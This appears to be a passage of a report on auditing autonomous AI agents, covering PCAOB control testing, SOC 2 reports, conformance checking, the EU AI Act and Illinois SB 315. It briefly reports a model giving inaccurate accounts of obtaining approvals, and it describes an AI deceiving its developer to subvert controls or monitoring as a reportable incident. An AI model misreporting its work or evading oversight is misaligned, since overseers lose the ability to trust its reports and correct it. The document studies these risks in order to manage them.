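*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how autonomous agents lose control, recorded many runs in which the agent omitted a required check, confirmation or wait but had no opportunity to cause the harm that step was meant to prevent. Such a run breaks a rule that requires the step, but not one that forbids only the harm.

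An agent may also look compliant because it had no way to break the rules. Banerjee and colleagues inspect the workflow graph for each type of business to see whether the agent could reach a forbidden tool. If it couldn't, the absence of forbidden calls in its runs is no evidence that the model would avoid the tool if it could call it. The agent would need a new test if someone later gave it access.

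Decisions about releasing and repairing the faulty email function should follow the artifact's verdict. The shop should stop sending marketing emails until it corrects the function, but it can let the agent go on handling refunds, which don't use the function. The shop owes nobody compensation for the first month, because no customer received an email they had refused.

The shop should confirm this from the ledger rather than from its monitor's verdicts. If the monitor checks runs with the same faulty function, it will also have passed any email to a customer who had withdrawn consent.

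## How law and audit practice separate design from operation

The shop's email function caused no violations in its first month only because the agent hadn't yet emailed anyone who had withdrawn consent. A financial auditor would recognise this problem, because auditors have long checked both whether a company's safeguards are well designed and whether they work in practice. Recent AI laws make a similar distinction, although they more often cover a company's procedures than an agent's runs.

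### Two tests of one control

PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing US public companies' controls over financial reporting. PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and a *control* is a procedure that prevents or detects errors and fraud, such as a manager's approval of large payments. The auditor tests two things:

- **Design effectiveness:** whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed.
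- **Operating effectiveness:** whether the control operates as designed, and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example requires a manager to approve every loan above €10,000. If the agent can split a €12,000 loan into two loans of €6,000, the control has a design fault, because neither loan needs approval. If the agent can't split loans, but an assistant without authority clicks "approve" while the manager is on holiday, the fault is in the control's operation.

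Under the standard, the severity of a design fault depends on how large an error could result and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss it, regardless of whether an error has occurred. By the same reasoning, the shop's email function was already deficient in its first month.

Operating effectiveness resembles runtime compliance, but it describes how a control performs over many cases. The PCAOB notes that a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time. An auditor might find one unapproved loan among several hundred and still conclude that the control was effective, even though the run that granted that loan violated the approval policy.

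An auditor who relies on a sample may also miss many violations. Suppose the auditor draws 25 of the year's 10,000 large loans at random and finds an approval for each. By the calculation used earlier for test runs, up to about 11% of the loans, or 1,100, could still lack one. If the agent's log has a field for approvals, a program can check all 10,000.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone isn't enough to conclude that a control is effective. This ranking also makes sense for agents. An agent's statement that it obtained approval is weak evidence, as the inaccurate accounts from GPT-6.1 Astra show. A log is better, and an auditor can get stronger evidence still by reapplying the approval rule to the logged loans.

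The standard generally treats an automated control as less risky than a manual one if the company's general controls over its computer systems are effective. That is reasonable for the shop's consent function, which does the same thing every time until somebody changes it, but less so for a language model that reads each application and decides whether a manager should see it. The standard lists the need for significant judgement as a source of risk, and this model would exercise judgement on every application.

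Auditors must also account for the time between a test and the date of their opinion. If an auditor tests a control in September for an opinion dated 31 December, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decide what further evidence is needed for the last three months. A significant change in that period, such as a new language model in the lender's agent, is a reason to gather more.

### A date or a period

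A company that buys a service usually can't audit the supplier, so it may ask for a SOC 2 report. For this report, an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over one or more of five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

There are two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the controls as of a point in time, according to Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011). It gives an opinion on their design but not on their operating effectiveness. A Type 2 report covers both over a period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives as commonly 12 months. For example, the Type 2 report on ANS (2025), a provider of managed IT services, covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. Auditors do their fieldwork on a sample of days across the period, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?*

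Neither type gives a verdict on an agent's artifact or on one of its runs. The table compares the four kinds of verdict, using the lender's approval rule:

| Verdict | What the reviewer judges | Time covered | Effect of one unapproved loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static code compliance | The agent's artifact | Every run it could produce | Refutes compliance, if the run used that artifact in an environment the check covered |
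| Design effectiveness (both SOC 2 types) | The control as the company prescribes it | A date for Type 1, a period for Type 2 | May reveal a design fault, or only a failure to follow the design |
| Operating effectiveness (SOC 2 Type 2 only) | The control as people and software performed it | A period | The control may still be effective |
| Runtime compliance | One run | That run | The run violates the policy |

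Suppose the company that hosts the shop's language model has a clean Type 2 report. The report is good evidence that the host restricted access to its servers, if the accountant tested that control. It doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the shop's agent had consent to send a particular email, because that depends on the shop's own records.

### Checking the log of a business process

Research on business processes comes closer to judging individual runs. A business process is a procedure that an organisation repeats many times, such as handling an insurance claim, and its software typically logs the events in each case. Researchers in this field separate three kinds of check:

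- **At design time**, an analyst compares a model of the process with the rules before anyone uses it. Guido Governatori and Shazia Sadiq have worked on this approach, known as compliance by design.
- **At runtime**, a monitor follows each case as it happens. Linh Thao Ly and colleagues published a comparison of such monitors in 2015.
- **Afterwards**, a program compares the event log with the process model. This is *conformance checking*, a technique associated with Wil van der Aalst.

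Suppose the lender's process model requires an income check before every decision. A conformance checker replays each logged application against the model and reports any decision without an earlier income check. The lender gets a result for each application, whereas an auditor of controls gives one opinion for the whole period.

A mismatch may mean that the process model is out of date, not that the lender broke a rule. If the lender now allows the agent to decline applicants below the minimum credit score without checking their income, the checker will flag every such case until someone updates the model.

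### The EU AI Act before and after a sale

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of an AI system, which develops it and puts it on the market, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. Many of these duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The lender's agent would therefore probably be high-risk, while the shop's support agent probably wouldn't.

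Some of the high-risk duties concern the system itself and others concern its use:

| Duty | When it applies | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Before marketing, with later updates | The system's design, development and testing |
| Conformity assessment | Before marketing | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements |
| Automatic logging | Built in before marketing and available throughout the system's life | The system's ability to record what happens |
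| Log retention | For at least six months | Records of use |
| Deployer monitoring | During use | How the system works for that deployer |
| Post-market monitoring | Throughout the system's life | Performance and continued compliance across all its users |

A *conformity assessment* is a check of a system against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Providers of credit systems can do this check themselves. Recital 81, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, lists a "robust post-market monitoring system" alongside the assessment and the documentation, so the provider is still responsible after the system passes.

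The logging duty links design and operation. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events. An inspector can check this from the artifact, because the requirement concerns what the system can record. The article does not limit the duty to what is technically feasible, although Kaptein and colleagues describe it that way.

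Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting post-market monitoring, and letting deployers monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

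The article has no such list for credit decisions. A lender could arguably satisfy the article with a log that has no field for a manager's approval. In that case, nobody could determine from the log whether the lender had followed its own approval policy.

The text in SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same six-month minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months could not give an auditor a full year of runs, or check a complaint that arrived in the eighth month after a run.

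These high-risk duties don't apply yet. Papers from early 2026, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, give August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it:

- Duties for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027.
- Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover now start on 2 August 2028.

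According to the regulation, the burden on companies is heavier than expected because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national conformity assessment bodies. Without those standards, a provider would have to work out for itself what an adequate log contains.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. If a system continues to learn during use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

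Some changes to the lender's agent would be easier to classify than others:

- If the provider corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, the change is probably not substantial.
- If somebody uses the agent to screen job applicants, its purpose has changed, so the modification is substantial.
- If the hosting company replaces the language model, the answer depends on whether the provider planned for this and how the new model affects compliance.
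- If the agent writes and saves a script that collects applicants' social media posts, it is using data that nobody assessed, even though no person decided to modify the system.

A hash can't show whether a change is substantial. To find out, the provider may have to repeat much of the testing a new assessment would require, including tests of the agent's compliance and task success.

The definition is harder to apply to an agent that changes during use, because there may be no moment when someone releases a new version. The provider can plan for some changes. For example, it could document that the agent may write scripts to read application forms but that these scripts cannot connect to the internet, which an assessor can test. If the provider wrote that the agent may create any tool it needs, it would have "foreseen" every change but given the assessor nothing definite to test.

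Article 12 partly addresses this problem because the logs it requires must help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. The logs for the lender's agent should therefore probably record new scripts, added tools and changes of model version. A log that covered only loan decisions would miss the social media script.

### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York law do not impose an equivalent requirement.

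From 1 January 2028, these large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework and audit duties. That covers three possible objects of an audit to different degrees:

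- **Procedures:** The audit covers these directly. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail.
- **Models:** The audit covers these mainly through the developer's own work. The developer must assess its models' risks and publish summaries, and the auditor can check whether it did so. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model.
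- **Runs:** The auditor may see records of runs if they are "reasonably necessary" to the audit, but the Act doesn't mention them specifically or require a verdict on any run.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. In that respect, the audit is closer to a SOC 2 Type 2 report than to a Type 1 report. However, it mainly covers the developer's operations. If the developer's framework requires a committee to review safety tests before a model's release, the auditor can check whether the committee did so. The model could still break a customer's policy after the developer passes the audit.

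A separate duty, to report critical safety incidents, depends more directly on what a model does. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the Act defines require actual harm, but a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can qualify without harm if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, an unsuccessful attempt might count. The definition excludes tests designed to elicit such deception.

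The law is less clear on whether the auditor must check these incident reports. The audit duty refers to section 10, but the reporting duty is in section 15. Section 10 does require the developer's framework to cover how it identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can examine that process. Under another provision, federal rules could replace the Illinois ones only if they included audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. This suggests that the legislators expected an audit to cover both.

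Like the EU, Illinois has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes qualify. The duty doesn't cover agents that other companies build with the model, so the developer would have nothing to report if the shop gave its agent a new email tool.

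Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists the Act among the laws taking effect on 1 January 2027, but the first audits come a year later. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act describes an auditing profession that does not exist.

California is regulating AI auditors without requiring companies to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two September 2026 laws that require these auditors to register from 2029. The laws cover audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. In a later order, the governor contemplates placing independent verifiers on site at the largest AI developers, where they could presumably observe more than an annual auditor would.

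According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new state-backed centre in New York will directly evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety frameworks.

No federal law requires AI audits. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes a voluntary White House accord in which the leaders of six companies agreed to use external auditors. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none has become law.

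### Whether logs are enough

Kaptein and colleagues argue that where a law demands prevention, an organisation can't comply just by logging everything its agent does and investigating violations, because checking a log afterwards cannot stop an action. Nian and colleagues place more emphasis on records, because blocking an action doesn't by itself let anyone establish later what happened and who was responsible. They argue that organisations need inspection before deployment and control during runs, as well as reconstruction afterwards.

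The case for prevention is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. If the agent sends an applicant's bank statements to the wrong person, even a perfect log of what happened won't reverse the disclosure.

Slow detection can also let one fault cause many violations. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the time between a violation and the verdict on it. If the lender's agent makes 200 decisions a day and someone reviews the log every 30 days, a fault could affect 6,000 applicants before the reviewer finds it.

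Some laws explicitly require prevention. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. A provider that only logged the images would therefore not comply. The regulation's recitals list possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and checking prompts at runtime.

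Deployers violate the same ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the material. A company that uses a poorly protected system to make lawful pictures therefore complies, even though the system's provider doesn't. A user who gets around adequate safeguards to produce banned material violates the ban, but the provider may have complied.

There are also good reasons not to rely on prevention alone. A monitor can block only the actions that pass through it, and blocking cannot enforce some policies, such as the erasure deadline. A new rule may stop legitimate work. Kaptein and colleagues themselves recommend first running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have flagged, and checking the results before allowing them to block anything.

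A monitor that prevents violations is itself a control, so an auditor also needs records showing that it operated as designed. Suppose the lender's monitor stops working for an hour. The lender could have configured the agent to stop too or to continue without supervision, and the auditor can't tell which happened without a log. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees.

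Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system and intervene. Human approval before each action would prevent some violations, but Kaptein and colleagues argue that it would satisfy the letter of this article while defeating its purpose, because a reviewer with too many requests may approve them without proper attention.

Financial auditing offers a sensible way to choose between preventive and detective controls. The PCAOB tells auditors to select controls for testing by whether they address the risk, not by how a company labels them. Detection may be enough if a company can find and correct an accounting error before it publishes its accounts. Likewise, the lender could rely on promptly reviewing logs to find applicants whom the agent wrongly declined, provided that it can still offer them a loan. But it should prevent the agent from sending bank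 statements to outsiders, because finding that violation the next day would be too late.

The AI Act's logging duty applies alongside duties on risk management, human oversight and security, so it does not settle the question alone. Those other duties sometimes require prevention, but they don't always require a monitor that evaluates every step. In the bank statement example, the lender's provider could build the agent without a way to send documents outside the company.
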